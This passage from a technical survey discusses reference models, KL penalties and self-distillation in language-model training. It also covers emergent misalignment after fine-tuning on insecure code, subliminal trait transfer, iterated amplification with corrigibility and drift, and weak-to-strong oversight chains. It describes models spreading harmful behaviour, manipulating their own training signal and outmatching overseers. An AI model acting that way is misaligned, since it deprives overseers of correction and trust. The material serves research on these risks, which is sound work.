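Shenfeld and colleagues also deliberately varied the distance from the starting network, which is better evidence than a correlation. They worked out which of all the fully correct ways to label the digits was closest to that network. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. So at least in this small network, the choice of algorithm mattered mainly because it determined where the network ended up.

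An example shows why reinforcement learning tends to keep a model close to its starting point. Suppose the starting model solves a problem by method A 30% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and otherwise fails. Removing the failures and keeping the successes in the same ratio gives 75% A and 25% B. This policy diverges from the starting model by 0.92 nats, the least possible for a policy that always succeeds. Training on human-written solutions that all use method B would instead move the model 2.30 nats away.

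Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to this closest policy. The proof idealises training as a series of exact projections. Plain gradient ascent, with the update rule from the coverage-collapse example, favours whichever method is already more common. By the time the policy succeeds 99% of the time, it uses A about 24 times as often as B, up from three times. It stays fairly close to the starting policy but loses some variety, and its divergence is 1.02 nats, when 0.86 would have been enough for the same success rate.

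### A weaker correlation

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found the same gap between the two methods with Llama and Qwen models. The supervised runs used correct answers written by a larger Llama model. The table gives changes in percentage points. Loss is averaged over tasks the model wasn't training on, and a negative loss is an improvement.

| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss elsewhere |
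| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 8B, instruction-following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instruction-following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The average includes two safety benchmarks along with the ability tests, so the table doesn't show what happened to safety alone. On a separate test of general conversation, supervised training on arithmetic puzzles cut the Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 from 41.6% to zero. After reinforcement learning on the same puzzles, the win rate was 42.0%.

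The link with divergence was looser here. Across all models, methods and tasks, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line would explain about 27% of the variation. This isn't directly comparable with an R² from a quadratic fit, and pooling different tasks makes the correlation look weaker. But some individual cases are hard to fit to a single law. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters diverged by 70.6 while learning arithmetic puzzles through reinforcement learning, and lost nothing elsewhere. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters diverged by only 3.0 during supervised training on general knowledge, and lost 14.0 points. When the same Qwen model learned the same subject from the larger model's answers, it diverged three times as much and lost slightly less.

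Chen and colleagues credit on-policy data instead. In one of their baselines, the starting model wrote five answers to each question and then trained on the correct ones. In theory, this produces the successful policy closest to the starting model. Yet the small Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks after training this way on general knowledge, and its measured divergence was large, so training must have overshot the distribution that the answers came from. Memorising a few particular answers to each question could have that effect. When the current model wrote new answers at the start of each epoch (one pass through the training questions), supervised training caused little or no forgetting in two Qwen models.

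Both teams agree that fresh samples from the learner matter. Shenfeld and colleagues found little forgetting when the model trained only on its own current correct answers, and a lot with a method that used outside examples of both good and bad answers. The teams disagree about whether distance from the starting model explains this. Distance seems to separate the two kinds of training reliably, but it looks like a poor measure of how much a particular model has forgotten.

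### Whether an explicit penalty adds anything

None of the reinforcement-learning runs in *RL's Razor* had an explicit KL penalty. Chen and colleagues normally used one with β = 0.05. When they removed it, the balance of learning and forgetting stayed about the same, except for Llama models trained on instruction-following.

The ablation tested a weak penalty, since a reference gives very little protection at β = 0.05 when rewards are 0 or 1. The runs were also short, at two epochs. In Zhang and Ba's search experiments, the penalty was even weaker, yet training collapsed without it. Still, the ablation shows that a model can learn a checkable task by reinforcement learning and keep its old abilities without any explicit anchor. Training on its own samples already keeps it near where it started. A penalty is more useful when the data come from elsewhere and pull the model away, as in supervised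 fine-tuning.

### Training on one task after another

A model that keeps its abilities through one round of training may still lose them over several. Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, then science, then tool use, then programming, and tested it after each stage. They compared GRPO without a KL penalty to the self-distillation methods from their single-task experiments.

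Self-distillation with a frozen teacher learned faster at first. It reached 56.4% on competition mathematics and later 65.7% on science, while GRPO reached 44.7% and 56.4%. By the end of the sequence, its mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, just above the 32.7% from before training. It scored 9.9% on tool use, compared with 48.9% before training. With a moving-average teacher and a 5% update rate, the model's scores collapsed after the third stage and stayed near zero. GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

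The comparison with GRPO has a large flaw, because self-distillation used a learning rate ten times as high as GRPO's. A model that takes smaller steps usually forgets less, and Wang and colleagues found that GRPO changed the weights least. The comparison between the two teachers doesn't have this problem. The model still forgot earlier tasks when trained with the frozen teacher, but it lost nearly everything when trained with the moving one.

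These results are also hard to reconcile with *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, which found that a model could learn new skills from its own moving average without losing old ones. The extra information in that work came from a different source, expert demonstrations.

Wang and colleagues give a theoretical reason why a self-teacher can move a model further than a reward does. For the model that uses method A 30% of the time and method B 10%, a teacher that has seen a solution by method B might give B 80%, A 10% and failure 10%. A student that matches this teacher succeeds 90% of the time, at a divergence of 1.37 nats from the original model. A policy that succeeds equally often but keeps the original three-to-one ratio of A to B is only 0.55 nats away. The extra 0.82 nats comes entirely from the teacher's preference for one correct method over another, and they prove that this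 excess is never negative. Their further claim that extra distance leads to extra forgetting relies on a link between the two that Chen and colleagues found to be only moderate.

An older copy can also help after training has finished. When the team took an equal average of the model's weights from before and after mathematics training, its score on a set of hard science questions rose from 58.7% to 62.3%, close to the original 62.9%. A variant that kept only the largest components of the weight change scored 50.2% on competition mathematics, preserving most of the gain, and reduced the average loss on other subjects from 0.9 points to 0.1. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, restored a model's lost instruction-following by using an earlier checkpoint as the teacher. Such a teacher needs no extra information, because its weights already differ from the student's.

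### Emergent misalignment and defences against it

Forgetting can affect safety training too. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with hidden security flaws. The models then began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour beyond the fine-tuning task emergent misalignment. One model suggested self-harm in reply to an everyday lifestyle question. Emergent misalignment is a practical problem for companies that let customers fine-tune their models, since a customer could cause it by accident.

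Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested several defences that a company could apply during fine-tuning:

- a KL penalty toward the frozen starting model, computed on the customer's training examples;
- a penalty on changes to the network's internal activations, called LDIFS;
- a persona vector, which adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training, so that the weights have less need to shift that way themselves;
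- an inoculation prompt, which tells the model during training that it is an evil assistant and is absent afterwards;
- interleaving, which mixes harmless examples into the training data.

The team also tried a more selective form of interleaving. It uses only harmless examples to which an aligned model assigns a much higher probability than deliberately misaligned models do, and it leaves out refusals. Both forms added 5% to the data.

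The team trained Qwen models with 7 billion parameters on subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine or security. A language model then judged their replies to general questions and to questions on the trained topic. To measure how much useful learning suffered, the team also trained models on three harmless tasks: algebra in which the symbols had swapped meanings, reading questions in Faroese, and school mathematics through reinforcement learning. In the table, the columns for harmful answers show averages across the four topics, and a dash means the team reported no result.

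| Defence | Harmful answers, general questions | Harmful answers, trained topic | Altered algebra, hardest level | Faroese | School mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 37.7% | 41.6% | 90.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 0% | 44.6% | 87.7% |
| Activation penalty | 18.8% | 36.0% | 37.7% | 39.5% | — |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | 22.8% | 39.2% | 48.8% | 38.3% |
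| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 34.6% | 38.4% | 43.0% | 91.0% |
| Interleaving, random | 2.2% | 35.5% | 38.2% | 40.9% | 91.3% |
| Interleaving, selected | 1.0% | 36.3% | 38.5% | 40.3% | — |

The KL penalty removed more than nine tenths of the general misbehaviour. With it, about 1% of replies to general questions were incoherent, compared with 18% without a defence. The penalty worked on questions that never appeared in training, although it measured divergence only on the training examples and the mathematics does not guarantee that its effect will extend beyond them.

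The penalty also nearly halved the harmful answers on the trained topic. Kaczér and colleagues count this as a sign that the penalty holds back learning of any kind, rather than as a benefit. On the altered algebra, the model learned nothing at the three levels with swapped symbols.

That failure is more complete than expected from the training objective. The penalty had a weight of 0.1. If the program averages it over tokens as it does the ordinary loss, even a correct token that the starting model gave a one-in-a-million chance should end up with a probability of about 69%. The implementation or the short training run may therefore have contributed. The Faroese result also suggests that the penalty alone does not explain the failure, since the starting model scored zero there too and the penalty did no harm. Each of these supervised results comes from a single run, although the Faroese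 gains reappeared with other random seeds.

The persona vector protected best against general misbehaviour, but it prevented reinforcement learning from working, and the model's score in school mathematics fell below the 66.3% it had achieved before training. The inoculation prompt was weak here but worked well in a 32-billion-parameter model. Selected interleaving had the best balance, though about 13% of the replies to general questions from the model trained with it were incoherent.

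Interleaving can also use an older copy of the model. In one variant, the starting model wrote the answers to the harmless questions, and the learner trained on them along with the harmful answers. General misbehaviour fell to 1.9%, and the learner gave fewer incoherent replies than it did with random examples. The copy's answers show the learner how the model used to respond to those questions, without restricting how it changes elsewhere.

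The protection may not last. According to Kaczér and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues (2026) also found that a KL penalty suppresses emergent misalignment, but a small amount of further training without the penalty brought it back. Soligo and colleagues' explanation is that becoming harmful in general takes a smaller change to the weights than becoming harmful on one topic only, and that the result is more stable. Training without the penalty therefore tends to make a narrowly harmful model harmful in general. A company that applies the penalty once and then lets someone else continue the fine-tuning may have gained very little.

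### Self-teachers for safety and privacy

Self-distillation can also teach safe behaviour directly. The choice of teacher then affects what the model learns and what it retains. Two studies from 2026 reached opposite conclusions about whether to freeze the teacher.

Models that refuse harmful requests in English often comply in languages with less training data, such as Javanese. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*. The student saw a harmful request in one language. The teacher, a copy of the same model, also saw the request in English and an instruction to reason in English before answering in the original language. They trained on four languages and tested on ten. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Lower is better for the failure rate, and higher is better for the two ability tests.

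| Teacher | Safety failures, MultiJail | Safety failures, PKU-SafeRLHF | General knowledge | Mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 21.7% | 22.1% | 64.7% | 64.9% |
| Frozen | 10.0% | 7.6% | 66.8% | 74.0% |
| Moving average, update rate 1% | 12.0% | 6.7% | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Moving average, update rate 2% | 14.7% | 6.7% | 64.6% | 69.2% |
| Moving average, update rate 5% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 58.5% | 69.2% |

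The frozen teacher gave the best overall result, although the two slower averages did slightly better on one safety test. At 5% the safety gains disappeared, and on MultiJail the model became less safe than before training.

The failure rate counts unusable answers as well as harmful ones, so a model that scores as "less safe" may not be giving more harmful answers. In a related run with a frozen teacher, which trained on the teacher's answers instead of the student's, the model failed on 64% of Swahili requests, but only 7% of its replies were harmful and the other 57% were invalid. The loss of general knowledge at a 5% update rate suggests that the model may have been losing its command of language too. That would still be bad, but it is a different problem from becoming willing to help with crimes.

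Freezing the teacher did not protect abilities by itself, and the extra information the teacher was given mattered at least as much. Qin and colleagues tested this with a Llama model by keeping the teacher frozen and varying that information. When the teacher was given a ready-made refusal, the student's general-knowledge score fell from 48.2% to 18.6%. When it was given the English request and the reasoning instruction together, the score stayed at 48.2% and safety failures on MultiJail fell from 21.2% to 2.0%. The failure rate with the ready-made refusal was much higher, at 11.6%.

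The privacy study, *It Takes Two* (2026), trained assistants that have access to a user's personal details. A good assistant shares only the details that a task needs, and the same detail may belong in a message to a doctor but not in one to an employer. The method uses two teachers, both copies of the student. One is given reasons to share certain details, and the other is given reasons to withhold the rest. The student's target is the geometric mean of the two teachers' probabilities.

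| Teacher | Withheld all private details | Shared all needed details | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 58.1% | 65.8% | 36.2% |
| Frozen | 74.0% | 65.2% | 47.1% |
| Moving average, update rate 0.1% | 85.2% | 64.1% | 55.3% |

The moving average did better on privacy and slightly worse on usefulness. The test set had only 73 tasks, with five responses to each, so the 8-point gap in the last column corresponds to about six tasks. The comparison used only one 4-billion-parameter model.

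The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The privacy teacher moved 10 to 50 times more slowly per step than the multilingual ones, and nobody tested such a slow average for multilingual safety. But the privacy teacher did not stay close to the starting model. With 590 training tasks and two per update, the starting weights make up 74% of a teacher updated at every step after one pass through the data, but only 0.01% after all 30 passes. The privacy researchers also kept the checkpoint that scored best on a separate set of tasks, which would have hidden a late decline.

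The starting model's existing abilities are probably a better explanation. The multilingual model already refused most harmful requests in English, so its frozen teacher could pass that skill on. The privacy model at first handled only about a third of the tasks correctly, and a moving teacher could improve as the model did. This is also a likely reason updated teachers did better on some reasoning tasks.

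### Subliminal learning

A teacher may pass on more than its designers intend. In 2026 Cloud and colleagues showed that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from seemingly unrelated data, an effect known as subliminal learning. For example, if a model told to prefer a certain animal writes lists of numbers, a student trained on those lists comes to prefer the same animal, even though the lists never mention it. Reading or filtering the data doesn't reveal the trait. Transfer is reliable only when the teacher and student share the same starting weights, as they always do when the teacher is an older copy of the student.

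In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested a KL penalty as a way to reduce subliminal learning in five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They prompted a copy of each model to favour an animal and had it write either number sequences or worked solutions to school mathematics problems. They then removed any text that named the animal and trained the original model on the rest. To measure the preference, they asked 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" and recorded the probability that the reply would begin with the animal's name.

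The penalty measures divergence from the frozen starting model. Its weight stays at the full value for the first of three epochs and then falls steadily to zero. The table gives average changes in percentage points.

| Training | Preference for the animal, number data | Preference for the animal, mathematics data | Mathematics accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data from a teacher with no preference | +0.03 | −0.17 | +25.2 |
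| Data from a teacher with a preference | +3.0 | +3.3 | +23.0 |
| The same data, with the decaying penalty | +0.2 | +0.9 | +22.2 |

On average, the penalty reduced gains in mathematics only slightly, but the reduction was larger for the Llama model, which gained 27.5 points with the penalty and 34.8 without it. Rewording the training prompts and freezing some of the network's layers were less consistent defences than the penalty.

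As the team weakened a very strong constant penalty, mathematics accuracy rose first and levelled off, while the preference for the animal kept growing after that. A moderate penalty could therefore keep most of the useful learning and block much of the trait transfer. Applying a penalty only in the first epoch worked better than a constant one, and concentrating penalties near the end worked worse.

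The result on timing is less convincing because the team averaged the trait's probability over checkpoints throughout training. A penalty in the first epoch therefore lowers a third of the measurements, even if the trait appears in full later. By a rough estimate, if the early penalty had only delayed the trait until the last third of training, the average would have been about 1.0 for number data and 1.1 for mathematics data. The measured averages were 0.2 and 0.9, so the penalty did more than delay the trait with number data, but the mathematics result isn't clearly different from a delay. Measuring the trait at the final checkpoint, after some further training without the penalty, would settle the matter and show whether a suppressed trait returns as easily as emergent misalignment does.

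### Behaviour on test prompts

All these safety tests score what a model writes in reply to chosen prompts. The test of general misbehaviour used eight questions, each in three formats. The privacy test searched only the final answers for listed details, not the reasoning before them. The same training that cut the rate of failing to withhold private details from 42% to 15% reduced leaks only from 57% to 47% in a separate privacy test where the model had to use software tools.

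Tests like these can show that a trained model still behaves like its predecessor on the prompts tested, but they don't measure its values, meaning what it would aim for in situations nobody has tried. The difference matters because Soligo and colleagues' model behaved well under the penalty but needed only a little further training to misbehave generally. The model's written reasoning isn't necessarily a better guide, because the UK AI Security Institute found in June 2026 that a KL penalty can make that reasoning a less faithful account of what the model does.

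## Iterated amplification: supervision built from earlier copies

Comparing a model with an older copy helps little on tasks that neither the copy nor any person can do well, such as judging a plan for a city's transit system. Few people could weigh every route, cost and risk, and the plan's effects would take years to appear. Christiano and colleagues designed iterated amplification for tasks like this, with copies of the current model helping a human reach an answer.

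Suppose a human wants to know which of two transit designs is better. The human asks one copy of the model to judge which design would be more useful, another to compare the costs, and a third to look for risks. The human then weighs the replies, which involves value judgements as well as facts, and picks a design. The model trains on the original question paired with the final answer, so that it learns to answer without the subquestions. It can learn to compare costs in the same way, from a round in which the human asked separately about construction, maintenance and disruption.

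At the start the model answers at random, so the human can answer only the questions that need no help. The model learns to answer those, and the human can then use copies of it to answer slightly harder ones. For the model to keep improving, the human and the copies together only have to do a little better than one copy alone. If the human uses two copies in each round and the imitation is perfect, the model after n rounds does the work of 2ⁿ − 1 people, or 1,023 after 10 rounds and over a million after 20.

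Having a human split every question and combine the answers would take a lot of the human's time, so a second network learns to predict how the human does both. This predictor generates the training data, but the human keeps supplying new examples because the answers from the model's copies change as the model improves.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes iterated amplification as training each new system on a combined answer that only approximates the correct one, whereas ordinary supervised learning uses correct labels. The human's way of splitting questions and combining answers is the only definition of a good answer.

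### Five algorithmic tasks

In the experiments, a hand-written program called the decomposer did the human's job. The table gives the number of calls to the decomposer for each task.

| Task | Typical question | Calls to the decomposer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up if the same shuffle is repeated k times? | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of a variable defined through other variables? | 6,000 |
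| Union find | Which label belongs to the tree that contains this point? | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps separate two points in a network? | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that fit a pattern? | 10,000 |

Supervised learning from correct answers needed tens of millions of labelled examples, at least hundreds of times as many examples as iterated amplification. Iterated amplification learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than supervised learning, and used about twice as much computation per question.

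The shuffling task shows how the recursion works. To find where an item lands after 13 shuffles, the decomposer queries the model for the item's position after 6, queries it again from that position for 6 more, and looks up the last shuffle directly. Lookups are always correct. The model must already be able to answer questions about 6 shuffles, which it learned to do from questions about 3, and the decomposer can answer questions about 3 by lookup alone.

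An error in either helper's answer normally makes the final answer wrong. If the model imitates the combined system correctly 99% of the time at every level, with independent errors, it gets 99% of questions right for 2 or 3 shuffles. For 4 to 7 shuffles, both helpers must also be right, so accuracy falls to 97%. It then falls to 93%, 86% and, for 32 to 63 shuffles, 73%, because 31 separate imitations must all be correct. Keeping accuracy at 99% on the longest questions would require an error rate of about 0.03% at each level.

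Christiano and colleagues observed a milder form of the same pattern. The model was always less accurate than the combined system it imitated, and at each level the combined system was slightly less accurate than the model had been one level down. These losses stayed small enough for the model to learn the task.

A decomposer can also correct some errors. In the shortest-path task, it asks the model for the first step of a route, then gets a second candidate by asking again or picking a random neighbour. It checks that both are connected to the starting point. If so, it asks for distances and keeps the closer one. If the answers are inconsistent, it can return a question mark instead of a guess. These checks still depend partly on the model, which supplies the distances.

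The results are good evidence that training on a moving target of this kind can work without correct labels. As Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, the results don't show whether people can split up real problems. They also don't show whether a person's values would be preserved, because the experiments used a program that has no values and follows the same correct rule every time.

### Averaged helpers

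The helpers used weights averaged over about 1,000 batches of training rather than the current model's exact weights, which Christiano and colleagues compare to using a target network. They report that early experiments suggested the averaging improved stability without materially slowing learning, but they give no figures for runs without it.

An average like this soon loses the starting weights, but the starting model answered at random, so there was nothing in it worth keeping.

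An older helper can also be useful when the model is capable enough to influence its own training. The scheme can run as a series of generations, each frozen while it helps train the next, or as a single model that trains continuously and helps supervise itself. Christiano thought the continuous version more practical, but warned in 2017 that it could settle into a state where the model manipulates its training signal and the manipulated signal rewards manipulation. He suggested that the human should sometimes work without the model's help, or that training should sometimes use an older version. The older version would help only if it came from before the manipulation began, and a moving average would eventually absorb the manipulation too.

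### Gates in game-playing programs

Game-playing programs use a similar loop, called expert iteration. A network suggests moves, a search program calls the network many times to find better ones, and the network learns to imitate the search. The search does the job that the human and helpers do in iterated amplification.

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained from scratch to play Go, used the best player so far to generate training games and replaced it only when a newer version won more than 55% of 400 games against it. A new version of equal strength would pass this test by luck about 2% of the time. The test also rejected most small improvements. A version with a true win rate of 52% would fail about nine times in ten, while one with a true win rate of 60% would nearly always pass.

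Its successor, AlphaZero, had no gate. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a single network that was updated continually, with the latest weights always used to generate games. AlphaZero beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40. The gate therefore wasn't necessary for strong play, but the result doesn't show that removing it helped, because AlphaZero also handled draws differently, stopped exploiting the symmetry of the Go board and no longer tuned its search settings for each game.

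KataGo, a later Go program, brought back the gate but made it much easier to pass. According to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), a candidate needed to win at least 100 of 200 games. An equally strong candidate passes 53% of the time, and one with a 48% chance of winning each game passes 31% of the time. The weaker candidate would have passed AlphaGo Zero's gate about once in 500 attempts.

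All three programs could do without a strict gate because the rules of the game decide who wins. If an older player misjudges a position, the results of later games can expose the mistake. Christiano and colleagues say the key difference between their method and expert iteration is that theirs has no such external objective. In their experiments, the tasks became harder once the model matched 85% of the answers in its training data. But the combined system had produced those answers, so an error shared by the model and its helpers would count as a success. Guo and colleagues' gate for refreshing a teacher could rely on known correct answers, which the hardest uses of amplification wouldn't have.

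### What the lag and the human each contribute

If each round keeps 99% of what the last model had, errors are independent and nothing corrects them, about 90% remains after 10 rounds and 37% after 100. A real chain may do better or worse, depending on how later rounds affect earlier errors.

Let dₙ be the distance between the model's aims and the human's after n rounds. Each round passes on c times the helpers' deviation and adds a new error e from imperfect imitation:

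dₙ₊₁ = c × dₙ + e.

If the human catches half of the helpers' errors, c is 0.5. If nobody corrects anything, c is 1. It can exceed 1, as in the shuffling task, where two helpers each contribute their errors and c is about 2. The table starts from d = 0 and sets e to 1.

| c | Deviation after 10 rounds | Deviation after 100 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
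| 1.1 | 15.9 | about 138,000 |

In this simplified picture, replacing the helpers with a moving average of past models slows drift but doesn't change c or e. The deviation still levels off at e/(1 − c) when c is below 1 and grows without limit when c is 1 or more. Whether drift ever stops depends on the human's part in each round, not on the lag. The lag also means that the helpers' new abilities reach the learner more slowly.

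Aims don't lie on a single scale, and c would differ from question to question. The equation still helps locate the disagreement about iterated amplification, because the two sides expect very different values of c. No experiment described so far has measured c for anything like human values.

The human's part is also less fixed than it looks, because the network that predicts the human's decisions can be wrong and the human sees only the subanswers the helpers write. If the helpers leave something out, even a perfectly consistent human will combine incomplete answers in every round.

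### Whether each round keeps the aims of the last

Christiano argues by induction, starting with a person whose aims are acceptable by definition. If a model trained to imitate that person acquires the same aims, and the person working with several copies of the model still has those aims, then the next model can acquire them from the combined system, and so on. The overseer is always slightly more capable than the model in training, so nobody ever has to control a system far beyond their understanding.

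Each step has to work, and Christiano pointed out in 2017 that a small chance of failure could grow exponentially from round to round. His main reason for optimism was that some errors correct themselves. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) calls an agent corrigible if it helps people notice and fix its mistakes, stay informed and remain in control. Such an agent may have a slightly wrong idea of what its overseer wants but still know that the overseer would want the idea improved, so when it helps build a successor, it aims for the overseer's preferences instead of its own distorted version. Christiano calls this a broad basin of attraction and compares it to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of on a balance beam.

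In terms of the equation, *Corrigibility* claims that c is below 1 as long as d stays small. If drift is large enough to destroy corrigibility, the model leaves the basin, and the argument gives no reason to expect it to return. *Corrigibility* also accepts that training a model to be corrigible may fail on unfamiliar inputs, so corrigibility can't protect against that failure.

The width of the basin depends on where corrigibility comes from. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* contrasts Christiano's version, which follows from an agent seeking its overseer's approval, with an older idea in which engineers build in corrigibility as a fixed property. In the older version, corrigibility gives the engineers a chance to improve the system's other properties, but nothing pulls the system towards corrigibility itself or repairs a flaw in it. Christiano also distinguishes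 his version, in which an agent cooperates because its overseer wants it to, from a more fragile kind, in which an agent cooperates only to further long-term goals it shares with its overseer. A slight divergence in values could turn an agent of the fragile kind into an adversary.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, raised several objections to iterated amplification in 2018. The most basic was that a system made of well-meaning parts need not be well-meaning as a whole. If thousands of kind people each carry out a few steps of a computer program by hand, the program may do something terrible without any of them knowing, because nobody sees enough of it. Yudkowsky's example was a group of helpers who each work for one day, long enough to learn some algebra. He asked how they could together invent an advanced, calculus-based method for training neural networks without blindly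 running a larger process that none of them understood. If the understanding exists only in the system as a whole, it is unclear how the helpers' good intentions could guide it.

Christiano replied that he wasn't assuming good parts always make a good whole. He thought misalignment arises when some process in the system optimises for the wrong thing. His plan was to start with weak agents that don't do this, combine them in ways that add ability without adding such a process, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning agents could still start a harmful optimiser. He thought the real disagreement was whether people can split up difficult thinking without starting one, and he hoped to settle it by finding concrete tasks on which the two of them would make different predictions.

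Yudkowsky also questioned the comparison with AlphaGo Zero. Suppose a Go network improves when it runs for 100 steps instead of one. Someone trains a second network to produce the result of those 100 steps directly, then runs that network for longer, and so on. Without the outcome of real games, there is no check on whether the later networks are still improving, and the process can converge on judgements whether or not they are correct. Iterated amplification can get no further than the human's judgement would with unlimited time. Christiano accepted this limit but thought that people who kept thinking would eventually reach good enough answers.

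Another objection concerned e, the error from imitation. Yudkowsky thought that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be a real advance, since it would have that person's aims and no hidden ones. But exact imitation may be harder than outperforming the person. For example, it is easier to build a Go program that beats a historical master than one whose games a scholar couldn't tell from the master's. If the imitation is inexact, the type of error matters more than its size. A copy that is slightly less clever than the original may be harmless, but a copy that only looks right to human judges could differ in any way those judges can't detect.

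Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible. He hoped to rely instead on a more capable overseer that could inspect the weaker model's internal reasoning, and on methods for finding the situations in which a model would behave worst. He acknowledged that both were unsolved problems. So the induction depends on tools that an older copy of the model doesn't supply.

Training by reward instead of imitation would add another difficulty. Christiano and colleagues expect many important applications to involve learning a reward function from the combined system and training the model to maximise it. Training would then reward the model for finding answers that the human and helpers overrate. This is the familiar problem of a flawed proxy, except that older copies of the model help produce the proxy.

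### Making the helpers more reliable

Using many helpers makes failure more likely, even without any change in aims. If each decision goes wrong 1% of the time and a single failure ruins the result, a combination of ten decisions fails 9.6% of the time. The failure rate grows with each round. If each round combines ten decisions from the round before, a failure rate of one in a million rises to 63% after six rounds.

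Christiano had proposed a partial remedy, reliability amplification, in 2016. Three agents discuss a decision, each proposes an action, and all three vote on which proposals they approve of. One of the most widely approved proposals then wins at random. If the agents fail independently with probability ε, and two sound agents always outvote a bad one, the group fails with probability

3ε² − 2ε³.

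For ε = 1%, that is 0.03%. The gain is smaller when the sound agents can't reliably recognise a bad proposal. If a single bad agent prevails one time in ten, the failure rate rises to about 0.32%.

Combining the two calculations shows that voting can keep errors from building up only if the helpers are already quite reliable. Suppose each round uses ten decisions, and three independent runs of the whole process then vote. A failure rate of 0.1% falls to 0.03% after one round, so reliability improves as the model becomes more capable. A failure rate of 1% rises to 2.6% and keeps rising in later rounds. The threshold is about 0.35%.

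This is the best case, because copies of one model share the same weights, and a question that confuses one copy will often confuse the others. If each copy fails on a certain question 90% of the time, taking a majority vote of three raises the failure rate to 97%. Christiano treated such questions as a separate problem. Using older copies as the other voters might add a little independence, but they share most of the learner's training history.

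He listed other limits too. Where many answers are acceptable, sound agents may fail to agree on one. If an agent picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one, and the good answers can't be told apart from the bad one, no vote will bring the failure rate below 1%. A bad agent that is much cleverer than the others could win the discussion. Time spent arguing leaves each agent less time for the task, so every gain in reliability reduces ability somewhat, and a further round of amplification has to make up for the loss.

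Reliability amplification therefore answers only part of Yudkowsky's argument. It can reduce occasional failures by agents that are usually benign. It doesn't help if every agent is benign but the larger process they carry out has aims of its own.

### Longer chains of overseers

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how well weaker models can oversee stronger ones in four settings: the deception game Mafia, debates, a search for backdoors hidden in code, and a simulated war game. They fitted curves relating success at oversight to general ability, then used them to analyse chains of this kind, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next.

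They measured the gap in ability in Elo points, the system used to rank chess players. A gap of 400 points means the stronger player is expected to score about 91% in an ordinary contest. At that gap, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the search for backdoors and 9.4% in the war game. The estimates were lower still for stronger systems. They calculated the chain from the fitted curves, with no human splitting up questions in each round, so these rates can't be used to estimate how often iterated amplification would fail.

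The analysis is relevant to how many generations a chain should have. Adding links makes each gap smaller and each step safer, but it also adds steps that can fail. If one large step succeeds 10% of the time and each of two half-steps succeeds 40% of the time, the two-step chain is better because it succeeds 16% of the time. If each half-step succeeds only 30% of the time, the chain succeeds 9% of the time, so the extra overseer makes success slightly less likely.

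## What published training recipes do with the reference model

Companies that train large language models can rarely afford to repeat a full-scale run with a different anchor. Their technical reports give the settings they chose and sometimes a reason, but seldom a controlled comparison. The reports are still useful because most controlled experiments used much smaller models. Huang and colleagues point out that even the leading open recipes show little consensus on basic choices such as which objective to optimise.

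### The fixed reference and long answers

OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) set the pattern for training on human preferences. Its reference model was the supervised fine-tuned model, kept frozen throughout reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that the policy might otherwise exploit errors in the reward model.

InstructGPT's scores on public language benchmarks fell despite the penalty, so OpenAI also kept training the model on pretraining text to repair them. Lambert notes this in *Lecture 10*, part of a 2026 course on post-training (the training that follows pretraining on text).

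This kind of penalty is awkward for models that reason at length. InstructGPT's algorithm, PPO, subtracts it from the reward at every token, so the total grows with the length of the answer. Suppose the model diverges from the reference by 0.01 nats per token and β = 0.05. An answer of 100 tokens then loses 0.05 from its reward, while 10,000 tokens of reasoning lose 5, far more than the reward of 1 that a correct answer might receive. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) warns that such a penalty may stop answers from growing longer. DeepSeek trained the model with GRPO, which puts the penalty in the loss rather than the reward.

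### Resets in the DeepSeek models

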